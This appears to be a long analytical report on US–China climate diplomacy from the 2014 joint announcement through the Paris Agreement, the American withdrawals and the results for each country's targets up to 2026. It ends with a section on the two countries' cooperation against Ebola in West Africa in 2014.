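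The American target sets a level of emissions, while China's sets the year in which its emissions stop growing but not the level at which they peak. China could meet its target by peaking at 10 billion tonnes or at 15 billion. On the day of the announcement, Climate Action Tracker's *China and US increase climate ambition* (2014) described the height of the peak as critical and unknown.

The announcement was not legally binding between the two countries. It set no penalty for missing a target, and neither side made its promise conditional on the other's performance. However, Xie told the Chinese magazine Caixin that the targets would gain legal force within China by going into the next two five-year plans, according to a digest of Chinese commentary, *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change* (2015). He also drew attention to the word "around", which he considered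 realistic for a government that did not want to promise what it might not deliver. Obama did not need a vote in Congress, which he would have lost, so his target depended on regulations that a court could strike down or a later president withdraw. The political scientist David Victor told Goodell it was not yet clear whether this was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement".

Some of the joint projects were more definite. According to the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, the two governments extended their Clean Energy Research Center for another five years and planned a large carbon storage site in China, with equal funding from each.

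Since 1992 the convention had referred to countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", which China had long read as support for the firewall. The announcement settled the old quarrel by repeating this formula and adding "in light of different national circumstances". China kept the principle, including the point that rich countries owe more, while the Americans got a qualification that undermined the two fixed lists. A country's circumstances change as it grows richer, and its duties can then change too.

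Each side could present this as a success. Experts at a Chinese government climate institute thought the acceptance of the old principles was a huge gain for China and mattered more than the numbers. *The Path to Paris* (China-US Focus, 2021), which is sympathetic to Beijing, judged that the global negotiations on this and related disputes had generally tilted towards the American position. Both judgements may be right, because governments could accept the principles and still apply them in a way that favoured the American position.

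### From Beijing to Paris

Negotiators from all countries met in Lima a month later and ran into the same dispute. They resolved it using text from the November announcement, according to CSIS's *Key Takeaways from Today's U.S.-China Climate Announcement*. The Paris Agreement then adopted almost the same wording.

When Xi visited Washington in September 2015, he and Obama issued a second statement, the *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change, Sept. 25, 2015*. They agreed that the treaty should distinguish between countries part by part, where appropriate, which was another step away from a single division between developed and developing countries. They also supported a common system for reporting and reviewing countries' actions, with flexibility for developing countries that needed it. Obama had interrupted Wen's meeting over reporting and review six years earlier.

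Both governments added promises. China said it would start a national market in emissions permits in 2017 and cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 60–65 percent from the 2005 level by 2030. The United States had just completed the Clean Power Plan, which in its final form called for a 32 percent cut in power-plant emissions. China also offered 20 billion yuan to help poorer countries deal with climate change. The White House's *The United States and China Issue Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015) valued this at $3.1 billion and called it by far China's largest such commitment. The United States had pledged $3 billion to the UN-backed Green Climate Fund, but China would pay through its own fund, which let it choose the recipients and take the credit.

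The Paris conference was still difficult. Stern remembers struggling with the Chinese delegation until two days before the end, though he thinks both sides knew by then that they had to finish.

In a third joint statement, in March 2016, the two presidents announced that their countries would sign the agreement on 22 April, the day it opened for signature. On 3 September, in Hangzhou, China, they handed the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, the documents by which both countries joined. The agreement could take effect only once at least 55 countries, producing at least 55 percent of the world's emissions, had joined. The United States and China together produced more than a third, and the agreement came into force that November. In the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016), the two governments also pledged to help secure a worldwide agreement that year to phase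 down HFCs, and nearly 200 countries adopted one in October.

Accounts differ on how much the two presidents contributed to the Paris Agreement. Stern's book, *Landing the Paris Climate Agreement*, presents the secret deal of 2014 as part of a seven-year story that runs from Copenhagen through several other conferences. Gallagher gives the deal more weight. She told Stephenson (2019), in *Climate change in the balance*, that the announcement set off a virtuous cycle, in which other governments reasoned that if those two could act, they could too. That is plausible but hard to check, because the other governments had already agreed to publish targets before Paris, and most would presumably have published something anyway. The influence of the announcement's wording is much easier to trace, from Beijing to Lima to the treaty itself. The two countries' joint entry in 2016 also had a direct effect,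 since they accounted for most of the 55 percent of global emissions that had to be covered before the agreement could take effect.

### Fear, smog and a wish for good news

In the announcement, the two presidents described climate change as "one of the greatest threats facing humanity". Bob Perciasepe, who headed an American climate policy institute, concluded in *Bob Perciasepe's statement on US-China climate announcement* (2014) that the leaders had decided the risks justified stronger action.

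Fear of climate change probably explains at least partly why the Americans sought the agreement. Obama and Kerry kept pressing Xi on the issue when it would win few votes at home, and Stern says that the United States has "no choice" but to work with China on a danger so serious. But fear does not explain the timing very well, because in 2009 Obama was already president, Stern and Xie were already the negotiators, and scientists were giving much the same warnings.

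Air pollution was part of what had changed in China. One study attributed 1.2 million premature deaths there in 2010 to it, and smog in Beijing and Shanghai had become a political problem. The American ambassador, Max Baucus, thought the leadership would face a "social revolt" if it did nothing. Goodell reports that American negotiators set out to persuade the Chinese that cutting carbon emissions would clean the air and make the regime more secure. The negotiators evidently did not expect fear of climate change to be enough.

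Xie said that pressure from inside China mattered more than pressure from abroad. He cited public anger about smog and the need to move the economy away from heavy industry, which used large amounts of raw materials. His position may have influenced this account, since most Chinese media had opposed foreign pressure on the country's climate goals and no official would have wanted to seem to yield to it. But the order of events supports him. In 2013, before anyone in Washington had thought of a joint announcement, China adopted an air pollution plan that aimed to bring coal below 65 percent of its primary energy by 2017.

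China also stood to gain commercially. Gallagher told Stephenson that China would never have made the commitment unless it believed this was in its own interest, and she pointed to its large investments in wind, solar power and electric cars. Chinese and American companies compete in these industries, so the pledge suited China's plans to get ahead in them and is hard to count as a sacrifice.

Obama had his own reasons for wanting a climate agreement. His party had just done badly in the congressional elections, and an agreement would be part of his legacy that he could secure without Congress. It also helped him defend his power station rules. Opponents of climate policy had always argued that American cuts were pointless while China did nothing, and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, quickly told Goodell that they could no longer say so. *Titans of the Climate*, by Gallagher and Xiaowei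 Xuan, a researcher at a Chinese state institute, traces how each country makes its climate policy at home. Its summary describes what the presidents announced as "complementary efforts". That description is fair, because each country's domestic programme became easier to defend once the other's existed.

These motives explain what each government promised, but each could have acted on them alone. The wish for some good news about the relationship better explains why they made the promises together. At their first meeting in 2009, Stern had suggested to Xie that climate could be a "positive pillar" between two countries that quarrelled about almost everything else. According to China-US Focus, tensions over the South and East China Seas, cyber security and trade rules made the idea more attractive after 2013, because both leaders wanted something to steady the relationship. According to the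 National Law Review's *The Road to Paris 2015*, the announcement seemed to matter inside China mainly as a sign of the country's standing beside the United States.

In 2014 a moderate amount of rivalry seems to have made cooperation more valuable to both leaders, although rivalry is usually seen as simply an obstacle that a common danger has to overcome. Rivalry probably has this effect only while both leaders want to reduce tensions and cooperating requires little of them. Climate also wasn't their only chance of a success. Fortune (2014) reported that the two governments had agreed to cut tariffs on a wide range of high-tech goods the day before the climate announcement.

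### How much would have happened anyway?

A month before the announcement, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a forecast of China's emissions. *Carbon emissions in China* (Zhang, Karplus and colleagues, 2014) used a model of the Chinese economy to compare two futures. In one, China kept improving its carbon efficiency at the existing pace. In the other, it carried out the economic and anti-pollution reforms that its government had recently announced. Emissions peaked about ten years earlier with the reforms. In the final version (Zhang, Karplus and colleagues, 2016), emissions under the reforms levelled off around 2030, at about 10 billion tonnes. Xi therefore offered Obama roughly the date to be expected if China carried out the reforms it had already announced for its own reasons.

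Other forecasters thought the promise would be even easier to keep. The research group Carbon Tracker expected Chinese coal demand to peak in 2016, and so expected emissions to peak long before 2030. Soon afterwards, Fergus Green and Nicholas Stern of the London School of Economics predicted a peak by 2025 and called China's date a "highly conservative upper limit", according to pv magazine's *LSE: China's carbon emissions likely to peak by 2025*. The White House itself expected China's emissions to peak before 2030, citing economic reform and the fight against air pollution.

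Chinese experts were less sure when emissions would peak. Xie said the think-tanks his government consulted had given dates from 2025 to 2035, or as late as 2040 if the government took no special measures. The pledge falls in the middle of that range. The Tsinghua–MIT forecast also assumed that China would impose higher taxes on fossil fuels, but governments often announce reforms and later drop them. Xie hoped that ambitious climate targets would help bring about the economic changes. If they did, the pledge itself had some effect because it made the reforms harder to abandon, though nobody could have measured this in 2014.

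The energy target, too, mostly reflected what China had already planned. The White House pointed out that raising the non-fossil share of energy to 20 percent by 2030 would require 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new nuclear, wind, solar and other clean capacity, more than all of China's existing coal-fired power stations. But Climate Action Tracker estimated that existing policies would bring the share to 16 or 17 percent by then. The target also allowed progress to slow down. China was already aiming to go from a little over 11 percent in 2015 to 15 percent by 2020, a gain of nearly 0.8 percentage points a year. Going from 15 to 20 percent over the following decade required only 0.5 points a year.

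The American target was further from the expected path of emissions. Climate Action Tracker found that the United States was not on course even for its earlier goal of a 17 percent cut by 2020, and that without new policies its emissions might level off or rise in the 2020s. To reach 26–28 percent by 2025, it would have to cut emissions by 2.3 to 2.8 percent a year after 2020, about twice the previous pace. But Obama had already ordered the main policy behind the target, the power station rules, in 2013. His advisers set the number by adding up what existing law and further executive action might achieve. They would have needed a target for Paris in any case, and there is no sign that they would have chosen a much lower one without China.

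On the five-level scale, the emissions targets were mostly parallel action. Each government announced what it already meant to do or, in the American case, hoped to do. The diplomacy involved slightly more cooperation. Stern says both sides understood that each had to be reasonably comfortable with the other's target before the presidents would appear together. China published a goal it would have preferred to keep private, and the Americans accepted a principle they had disputed for years. Together with the shared work on the treaty and on HFCs, these adjustments amount to a mild form of coordinated action.

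None of this overrode the rivalry. Worry about who gained more persisted throughout, and the columnist Charles Krauthammer soon called the deal the most one-sided since the sale of Manhattan for $24. The negotiators had addressed that worry by keeping the concessions small. Neither country had to give up an industry or a technology to the other, and they split the cost of the carbon storage project equally.

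## What became of the 2014 climate commitments?

The 2014 commitments should have been easy to keep because they required little of either government, but the United States missed its target by a wide margin. China seems to have met its main target about six years early. Within three years of the commitments, the United States had announced that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, and by the end of 2026 official climate cooperation between the two countries had stopped three times. Whether their diplomats were talking had very little effect on either country's emissions.

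### The first American exit

In 2014 David Victor wondered whether the promise came from the United States or only from Obama. President Trump answered this on 1 June 2017, when he announced that the country would leave the Paris Agreement. The treaty's rules delayed the exit until November 2020, but the regular talks with China ended much sooner. In ChinaFile's 2021 exchange among specialists, *How Should the U.S. Approach Climate Diplomacy with China?*, one contributor wrote that the talks had thrived until the "wrecking ball" of the Trump presidency.

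Trump defended the decision in terms Grieco would have recognised, saying the agreement was less about the climate than about other countries gaining a financial advantage over the United States. He also complained that China could do whatever it wanted for 13 years. Rivalry with China gave him a good argument for withdrawing, but he would very probably have done so anyway. He had promised to abandon the agreement during his 2016 campaign, before he had any dealings with Xi. Two months before the announcement, he had hosted Xi in Florida and spoken warmly of him, and the trade war did not begin until the following year. His party had also opposed binding emissions targets since Kyoto.

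China stayed in the agreement. In September 2020, two months after the two governments had closed each other's consulates, Xi told the UN General Assembly that China's emissions would peak "before" 2030 instead of "around" it, and that China would reach carbon neutrality by 2060, removing as much carbon dioxide from the air as it emitted. This went well beyond what Obama had obtained, and Xi offered it when relations were bad and the United States was not asking for it. He may have wanted China to look responsible while the United States was leaving the agreement, and European governments had also been pressing him.

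### An oasis in a desert

The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement under President Biden on 19 February 2021, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Biden promised to cut emissions to 50–52 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. He made John Kerry his climate envoy, and China brought back Xie Zhenhua.

US–China relations had changed a good deal since Kerry and Xie last worked together. In March 2021 senior officials from both countries traded accusations on camera in Alaska. A month later Kerry and Xie met in Shanghai and issued a joint statement committing both countries to cooperate on the climate crisis. The statement listed subjects for further discussion but contained no new emissions targets, so it counts as talk.

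Kerry wanted to keep climate separate from other issues. Another ChinaFile contributor doubted that this could last, because disputes between the two countries had already reached the clean energy industries. Washington was restricting imports of a solar panel component because of human rights abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing was considering limits on exports of rare earths used in wind turbines.

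China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, rejected the idea of separating climate from the rest of the relationship. Speaking to Kerry by video link in September 2021, he said the Americans hoped climate could be an oasis in the relationship, but an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. He was warning of issue linkage, which means making cooperation on one issue depend on concessions or conduct in another.

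A government can use linkage in this way only if it thinks the other side wants the cooperation more. If both governments had believed the talks were protecting them from a catastrophe, China would have hurt itself as badly as the United States by walking out. Wang's warning therefore suggests that Beijing saw the talks at least partly as a favour to Washington. Beijing may still have cared about climate change, because China could go on building wind farms whether or not its officials met Kerry.

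The talks continued for another eleven months. At the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November, the two envoys surprised other delegations with a joint declaration. China said it would draw up a national plan to control methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and would reduce its coal consumption during its 2026–30 five-year plan. The two governments also agreed to set up a working group on climate action in the 2020s, which was to meet in the first half of 2022.

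After Nancy Pelosi went to Taiwan, China announced eight measures on 5 August 2022. The China Aerospace Studies Institute (2022), an American military research centre, published a translation. China cancelled three military contacts and suspended work with the United States on illegal migrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate. Washington wanted several of the suspended kinds of cooperation, which fits the idea that China regarded climate talks as something it could withhold.

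Xinhua's *US must bear consequences of climate talks suspension* (2022) quoted a foreign ministry spokesman who called the one-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China, the political foundation of US–China relations. He held the United States responsible for the consequences of the suspension. China Daily reported that Kerry found the suspension disappointing. Kerry said it would punish the whole world, especially developing countries.

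The suspension shows that this cooperation could stop within days if the rivalry suddenly worsened, even though the danger had not changed. It affected emissions much less. On 16 August, eleven days after China suspended the talks, Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. Congress had been arguing over versions of it for more than a year, and nothing in it depended on China's cooperation.

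Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Bali on 14 November 2022, after a break of about a hundred days. But the Glasgow working group was still not operating a year later, when Kerry and Xie met at Sunnylands, the Californian estate where Obama and Xi had made their first climate deal.

The Sunnylands statement of November 2023 was more detailed than its predecessors. Both governments backed efforts to triple global renewable energy capacity by 2030. They also expected to replace enough fossil fuel to cut emissions from electricity generation meaningfully during the 2020s. Both said their 2035 targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, whereas China's earlier targets had covered only carbon dioxide. A month later, the UN conference in Dubai adopted the goal of tripling renewables and called on countries to move away from fossil fuels in their energy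 systems.

Like the 2014 pledges, most of this was close to what the two governments already planned. China was building wind and solar power so fast that a promise to speed up required little extra effort. The agreement to cover all greenhouse gases was a real change, and China kept to it in 2025, after the United States had again decided to leave the Paris Agreement. By then, however, the Dubai conference had encouraged every country to cover all gases.

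### The second exit

Trump ordered another withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2025).

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the US government to leave 66 international organisations, including the 1992 climate convention and the UN's scientific panel on climate change. A second United Nations notice, also called *United States of America* (2026), records that the withdrawal from the convention will take effect on 27 February 2027. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to return to the agreement would have to rejoin the convention too. American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's approval of the convention in 1992 would still count.

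JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quotes the administration's complaint that many of the organizations promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". Competition with China can hardly explain withdrawing from all 66. The order also came between Trump's friendly meeting with Xi in South Korea and his visit to Beijing, so the United States took its most drastic step away from climate cooperation while relations with China were improving.

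Climate seems to have had little place in the leaders' later diplomacy. CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) named trade, investment, AI, the war with Iran and Taiwan as the likely subjects of the September summit. On 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, the United States, China and Russia issued a joint declaration on energy, agreeing to produce more refined oil products after the war with Iran had disrupted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026) notes that the declaration contained no specifics or timelines, and that Xi had opened the same summit by urging countries towards a "green and low-carbon transition".

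At the UN climate conferences, the two countries no longer worked together. The United States sent no official delegation to Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, its first absence in three decades, according to The Standard's *China finds bigger role as US sidesteps Brazil climate summit*. China's pavilion dominated the entrance hall, and its diplomats did some of the quiet persuasion that Americans used to do. But China did not take over all of the old American role. Xi, like Trump, stayed away from the leaders' meeting. China's negotiating bloc wanted the agenda to include money from rich countries and "unilateral trade measures", according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 13 November 2025* (2025). The EU's charge on imports from countries with weaker carbon pricing is one such measure. In *COP30* (2025), the Polish Institute of International Affairs blamed the conference's poor results on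 the American absence, China's concentration on its trade interests and a defensive European Union.

The next conference, in Antalya, Turkey, went worse. The Turkish and Australian chairs proposed a "pact" without clear references to curbing fossil fuels, and the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). China sent its vice-president, Han Zheng, to the leaders' meeting. Its negotiators told the opening session that a signal of solidarity mattered more than "specific problems", according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026* (2026). China was disappointed when the pact failed. In Lima in 2014, text that the US and China had already settled rescued the final agreement. Antalya had no such text, though it might not have helped, because the dispute over fossil fuels was at least as much between Europe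 and the oil producers.

The Americans who attended COP31 in Antalya did so unofficially. After the Democrats' victories in that month's congressional elections, lawmakers and governors filled the venues and promised that their country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility", as Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*. Other governments have some reason for caution, because the United States has helped to write the agreement, left it, rejoined it and left it again.

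Cooperation has broken down three times since 2014, and rivalry caused only the shortest break. American party politics caused the other two, one lasting more than three years after 2017 and one that began in 2025 and had not ended by December 2026. Relations between the two countries were fairly good in mid-2017 and again in 2026, so hostility alone does not explain the two longer breaks.

The two causes overlap. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries, including China, from new commitments. That resistance is one reason Obama had to rely on measures that a successor could easily undo. So rivalry probably didn't cause the exits of 2017 and 2025, but it helped make them possible.

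### What happened to the targets

The table compares the main promises of 2014 and 2015 with what followed.

| Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US: cut greenhouse gas emissions 26–28% below 2005 | 2025 | 18% below in 2025 |
| China: carbon dioxide emissions stop growing | Around 2030 | Flat or falling overall since March 2024 |
| China: about 20% of primary energy from non-fossil sources | 2030 | Just under 20% in 2024 |
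| China: emissions per unit of economic output 60–65% below 2005 | 2030 | About 55% below in 2025 |
| China: open a national market in emissions permits | 2017 | Trading began in 2021 |

The American figure comes from *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* (Gaffney and King 2026), a report for the research firm Rhodium Group. Emissions rose 2.4 percent in 2025, mainly because a cold winter increased heating and expensive natural gas led power companies to burn more coal. Rhodium Group found that Trump's new policies had not yet made a meaningful difference. Without that year's rise, emissions would still have been only about 20 percent below their 2005 level, so the target was out of reach before Trump returned to office.

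American emissions have fallen by an average of about 1 percent a year since their peak in 2007, and the target required more than twice that pace after 2020. Much of the cut was supposed to come from the Clean Power Plan, which never took effect. The Supreme Court blocked it in February 2016, and the first Trump administration later repealed it. Power stations still met the plan's 2030 goal by about 2019, because gas, wind and solar power had become cheaper than coal. Emissions from cars, factories and buildings fell much less.

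The Inflation Reduction Act might have made up some of the difference later. In 2024 the Rhodium Group expected 2035 emissions to be 38–56 percent below their 2005 level. After Congress cut the law's tax credits and the administration began repealing climate rules, Rhodium lowered its forecast to a reduction of 26–35 percent. At the low end of that range, the United States would not reach its 2025 target until 2035.

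US emissions may also become harder to track, although at Copenhagen the United States had wanted outsiders to review China's figures. The Environmental Protection Agency released its emissions inventory for 2023 only after a freedom of information request, and the Rhodium Group thinks the agency may publish no more inventories under this administration.

China's carbon dioxide emissions have probably peaked, though nobody can be sure for some years. In the third quarter of 2026 they were 3.1 percent lower than a year earlier, the largest quarterly drop since the COVID-19 lockdowns of 2022, according to *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta 2026). Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, compiles these estimates from official and commercial data. By his estimates, emissions have plateaued since March 2024, though they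 rose 2 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and have fallen since.

Some of the recent decline may not last, because it followed the oil crisis. Myllyvirta's *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (2026) attributes only about a third of the drop in oil consumption in the first half of the year to the growing use of electric vehicles. A construction slump has also reduced demand for steel and cement. But China had 204 gigawatts of coal-fired power stations under construction, and it was wasting large amounts of wind and solar power because its grid and electricity market could not absorb it. The International Energy Agency still dates the peak only to "before 2030".

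The 2014 announcement did not limit how high China's emissions could rise before levelling off, which the Tsinghua and MIT researchers had expected to happen at about 10 billion tonnes a year. Estimates differ according to what they include, but most now put China's emissions between 11 and 13 billion tonnes. Emissions therefore appear to have peaked earlier than China promised and at a higher level than those researchers expected. If so, Fergus Green and Nicholas Stern were right to call 2030 a conservative upper limit for the date of the peak.

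China reached its non-fossil target early and has replaced it with a goal of 25 percent for 2030. Progress on emissions per unit of output was slower. They fell by 12 percent between 2020 and 2025, short of the 18 percent called for in the five-year plan, according to Carbon Brief's *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months*. Reaching 65 percent below the 2005 level by 2030 would require a further cut of about 23 percent. Reaching 60 percent, the lower end of the 2015 pledge, would require a cut of about 12 percent, the same as in the previous five years.

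In September 2025 China announced that by 2035 its emissions would be 7–10 percent below their peak. Reuters' *China's CO2 Emissions Haven't Risen For 18 Months, Analysis Finds* calls this the country's first commitment to reduce emissions, though a smaller one than many had hoped for. China also aims to get more than 30 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources by then, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The International Energy Agency expects existing policies to lower China's energy-related emissions by 1.9 billion tonnes, or roughly 15 percent, by 2035. The pledge and the forecast cover different gases, so the comparison is rough, but China again seems to have promised less than it is likely to do.

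China has, however, weakened its commitment on coal. Xi said in 2021 that consumption would gradually fall between 2026 and 2030, and the Glasgow declaration repeated the commitment. In the plans it published in 2026, China said only that consumption will "enter a plateau". Fear of blackouts is a more likely reason than the American exit, even though the exit left Washington unable to complain. China suffered serious power shortages in the autumn of 2021 and approved many coal plants soon afterwards.

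### Did competition do more than cooperation?

If China met its targets mostly for its own reasons, its rivalry with the United States might have helped the climate more than the joint statements did. Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College and Gabriel Collins of Rice University made this case in *Competition With China Can Save the Planet*, a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay.

Erickson and Collins argued that Beijing would use climate talks to extract concessions on other matters while it went on burning coal. They therefore recommended that the United States and its allies put pressure on China, above all by taxing imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Chinese manufacturers, who rely heavily on coal power, would then lose sales until they cut their emissions. They also recommended that the allies invest in their own clean energy industries, so that they no longer depended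 on Chinese ones. They expected China to become more willing to cooperate once it was losing the competition.

Some of the ChinaFile contributors favoured a friendlier race, in which the country selling the best clean technology would gain markets and influence. One observed that a common "enemy" had united the two American parties on industrial policy when little else could. This reverses the usual argument about shared threats, since fear of a rival prompted action on a danger that was not frightening enough by itself.

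Erickson and Collins were right about linkage, as China showed a year later. There is also good evidence that commerce has cut emissions more than any joint statement has. In September 2026, electric vehicles, including plug-in hybrids, made up 67 percent of new passenger car sales in China and half of new heavy truck sales. Analysis reported in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 29 October 2026* (2026) estimates that the clean energy equipment China exports in 2026 will avoid 450 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in other countries, about 2 percent of their emissions. The United States is missing its 2014 target by at least 500 million tonnes a year, so one year of Chinese exports would offset much of the shortfall. The real saving is smaller, since some buyers would otherwise have bought from more expensive suppliers.

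It is less clear that competition with the United States was responsible. China's solar industry grew by selling to Europe, where subsidies had created demand. The Chinese government supported batteries and electric cars because it wanted cleaner air, less imported oil and a car industry that could succeed abroad, and Chinese companies fought their fiercest price wars with one another. Hardly anyone tried the strategy that Erickson and Collins recommended. The United States never adopted a carbon tax on imports, and the EU began charging one only in 2026, after China's emissions had levelled off.

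The American record is harder to reconcile with the argument that rivalry with China can sustain climate policy. Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits had presented them as a way to catch up with Chinese manufacturers, but Congress cut them back in 2025, a few months after the two countries' tariffs on each other had passed 100 percent. Sales of battery-powered and plug-in hybrid cars, which made up nearly 10 percent of the American market that year, dropped sharply once the credits for buyers expired. Politicians who did not want a climate policy found other ways to compete with China, including tariffs and export controls.

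Those barriers harm the climate by making solar panels more expensive, which slows the construction of solar power, especially where gas is cheap. John Helveston, Gang He and Michael Davidson estimated in *Nature* in 2022 that a global market for panels had saved American installers about $24 billion between 2008 and 2020, compared with a gradual shift to domestic suppliers. They also estimated that panels would cost 20–25 percent more in 2030 if countries made that shift after 2020.

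The Biden administration knowingly accepted this tradeoff. In May 2024 it raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars to 100 percent and on solar cells to 50 percent, less than a week after Chinese and American climate envoys had met in Washington. It wanted Americans to drive electric cars, but where that aim conflicted with keeping out Chinese cars, it chose to keep them out. On the five-level scale, this is cooperation that fails to override rivalry, because the talks continued but neither side gave up an advantage for them.

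Kate Logan, who directs the Asia Society's China Climate Hub, proposes a compromise in The Politic's *Collaboration in the Face of Competition*. Chinese companies would bring their technology to the United States in partnership with American ones, creating local jobs and helping to build clean power faster. China once had access to foreign car makers' expertise on similar terms. But the proposal requires China to share the technology that put it ahead, and Beijing now seems as reluctant to do that as Washington is to depend on a rival. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 12 technologies for making solar products, citing national security. Days later the head of its delegation to the Antalya conference called for clean energy technology to flow freely.

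## How closely did the two countries work together against Ebola in 2014?

When Ebola broke out in West Africa in 2014, American and Chinese disease specialists had already been working together for a decade, mainly on influenza. The partnership grew out of the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often deadly lung disease that spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003. The Chinese government handled it badly at first. Afterwards, specialists in both countries thought another dangerous virus might well emerge in China, because the country has a huge population, fast-growing pig and poultry farms, and many shoppers who prefer to buy live birds.

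In 2004 the US CDC and the China CDC's influenza centre signed an agreement to improve China's watch for new strains. Shu, Song and colleagues (2019), in *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration*, count more than 2,500 Chinese health workers who trained with American support over the next ten years. Fifteen scientists from the influenza centre also studied at the US CDC in Atlanta, some for as long as 18 months, and in 2007 the American agency posted its first influenza specialist to China. The number of laboratories in China's influenza network grew from 8 to 408, mostly with Chinese money. American health agencies at one point had ten or twelve Americans and about 40 local specialists in China, before Washington withdrew most of them after 2017, according to ChinaFile's *Is U.S.-China Cooperation on COVID-19 Still Possible?*

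Both countries benefited from the partnership. When a new influenza, H1N1, spread around the world in 2009, the US CDC sent the virus's genetic sequence to its Chinese partners, who used it to make test kits for laboratories across China. Four years later, a bird flu called H7N9 began infecting people in China. The influenza centre reported the first case to the WHO within a week of receiving the sample, and shared the virus with laboratories abroad. Two American epidemiologists travelled to China to help analyse the outbreak. Shu and colleagues judge the partnership a success, as might be expected since they worked for the agencies involved, but China did report H7N9 promptly, which it had failed to do in the early months of SARS.

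Yuelong Shu, the influenza paper's first author, later led one of the Chinese laboratory teams in Sierra Leone, according to *On the ground in Western Africa* (Liu, 2016), a memoir by a China CDC scientist who also worked there.

### A graph for the ambassador

Health authorities in Guinea confirmed an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and the virus soon reached Liberia and Sierra Leone. Ebola spreads through contact with bodily fluids and is often fatal, and doctors then had few treatments. The WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August. By the time the outbreak ended, the virus had infected more than 28,600 people and killed more than 11,300.

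Gayle Smith, who coordinated the response at the US National Security Council, later wrote about it in *How Foes Can Defeat a Common Enemy*, for the CSIS–Brookings project on collaboration between rivals. By her account, the US approached China because President Obama wanted the epidemic over and was telephoning leaders around the world to ask what they could contribute, not because of its China policy. The responders were especially short of mobile laboratories. Without a test nearby, sick people travelled from their villages to crowded towns in search of care and took the virus with them.

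Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, was in Beijing in September to prepare for his November visit and used the trip to ask for more Chinese help. Xi approved a larger response later that month. Both countries also backed a UN Security Council resolution that declared the epidemic a threat to international peace and security.

Smith and Ryan Hass, the council's China director, then called on the Chinese ambassador, Cui Tiankai. For most of the meeting each side recited what its government was already doing. Then Smith showed Cui a US CDC graph projecting that cases would rise sharply if nobody slowed the spread, and told him that only their two countries were big enough to bend the curve. Cui promised to speak to his government. In November he asked to see the two Americans privately and showed them a photograph of US military personnel unloading mobile laboratories from Chinese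 planes. "We are bending the curve together," he told them. He had framed a copy of the photograph for his own office.

The dates don't support the idea that the graph led to the laboratories. By 18 September, the day the Security Council passed its resolution, WHO (2014) had already welcomed China's promise of a mobile laboratory for Sierra Leone and a team of 59 people, and Smith places the meeting with Cui after the resolution. The photograph is also a little puzzling, because the American force was in Liberia. Huang (2017), in *China's Response to the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*, mentions US Air Force forklifts unloading Chinese supplies there, so the picture may have shown a different cargo. Smith's account is still the best there is of how the two governments dealt with each other, but it is stronger evidence of their goodwill than of its results.

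The two countries worked together most closely in Sierra Leone. Rice (2020), in *Six Crises*, recalls Americans and Chinese working alongside each other in a Chinese laboratory. The Fogarty International Center's *US-China renew commitment to global health security* (2015) reports that Sylvia Burwell, the US health secretary, told a visiting Chinese delegation in June 2015 that this partnership had helped turn the tide of the epidemic. Hosts tend to praise their guests, so her remark may overstate the partnership's effect.

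In 2015 two Chinese specialists, Shuyu Wu and Yuzhi Zhang, took the US CDC's Ebola test to a new laboratory that China had built at Jui, near Freetown. According to a photograph caption from the CDC (2015), they could get supplies and training to the laboratory quickly because they shared a language with its staff. Liu adds that the laboratory worked with Sierra Leone's health ministry, the WHO and the US CDC to study how long the virus persists in survivors, which doctors needed to know in order to advise them.

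### What each country put in

During Obama's visit to Beijing that November, the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2014) described American and Chinese health personnel as working "side-by-side". That fairly described the laboratory in Sierra Leone, but not the military effort. Smith says there was no practical coordination between American and Chinese soldiers on the ground, though both armies sent people to the same planning meetings. Huang likewise found no indication that Chinese army medical teams worked closely with American or British ones. Some help was indirect, as when Chinese soldiers trained a Liberian engineering company that then helped the US Army build a treatment centre.

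The two efforts also differed enormously in size. Smith is the source for the American troops in the table, and Huang for everything else.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Funding in 2014, by the UN's count | $1,763 million (48.7% of the total) | $47 million (1.3%) |
| Treatment units | 15, with 1,700 beds | 1, with 100 beds |
| High-security laboratories | 12 | 2 |
| People | 3,000 troops announced, besides health workers | 1,200 health workers in all |

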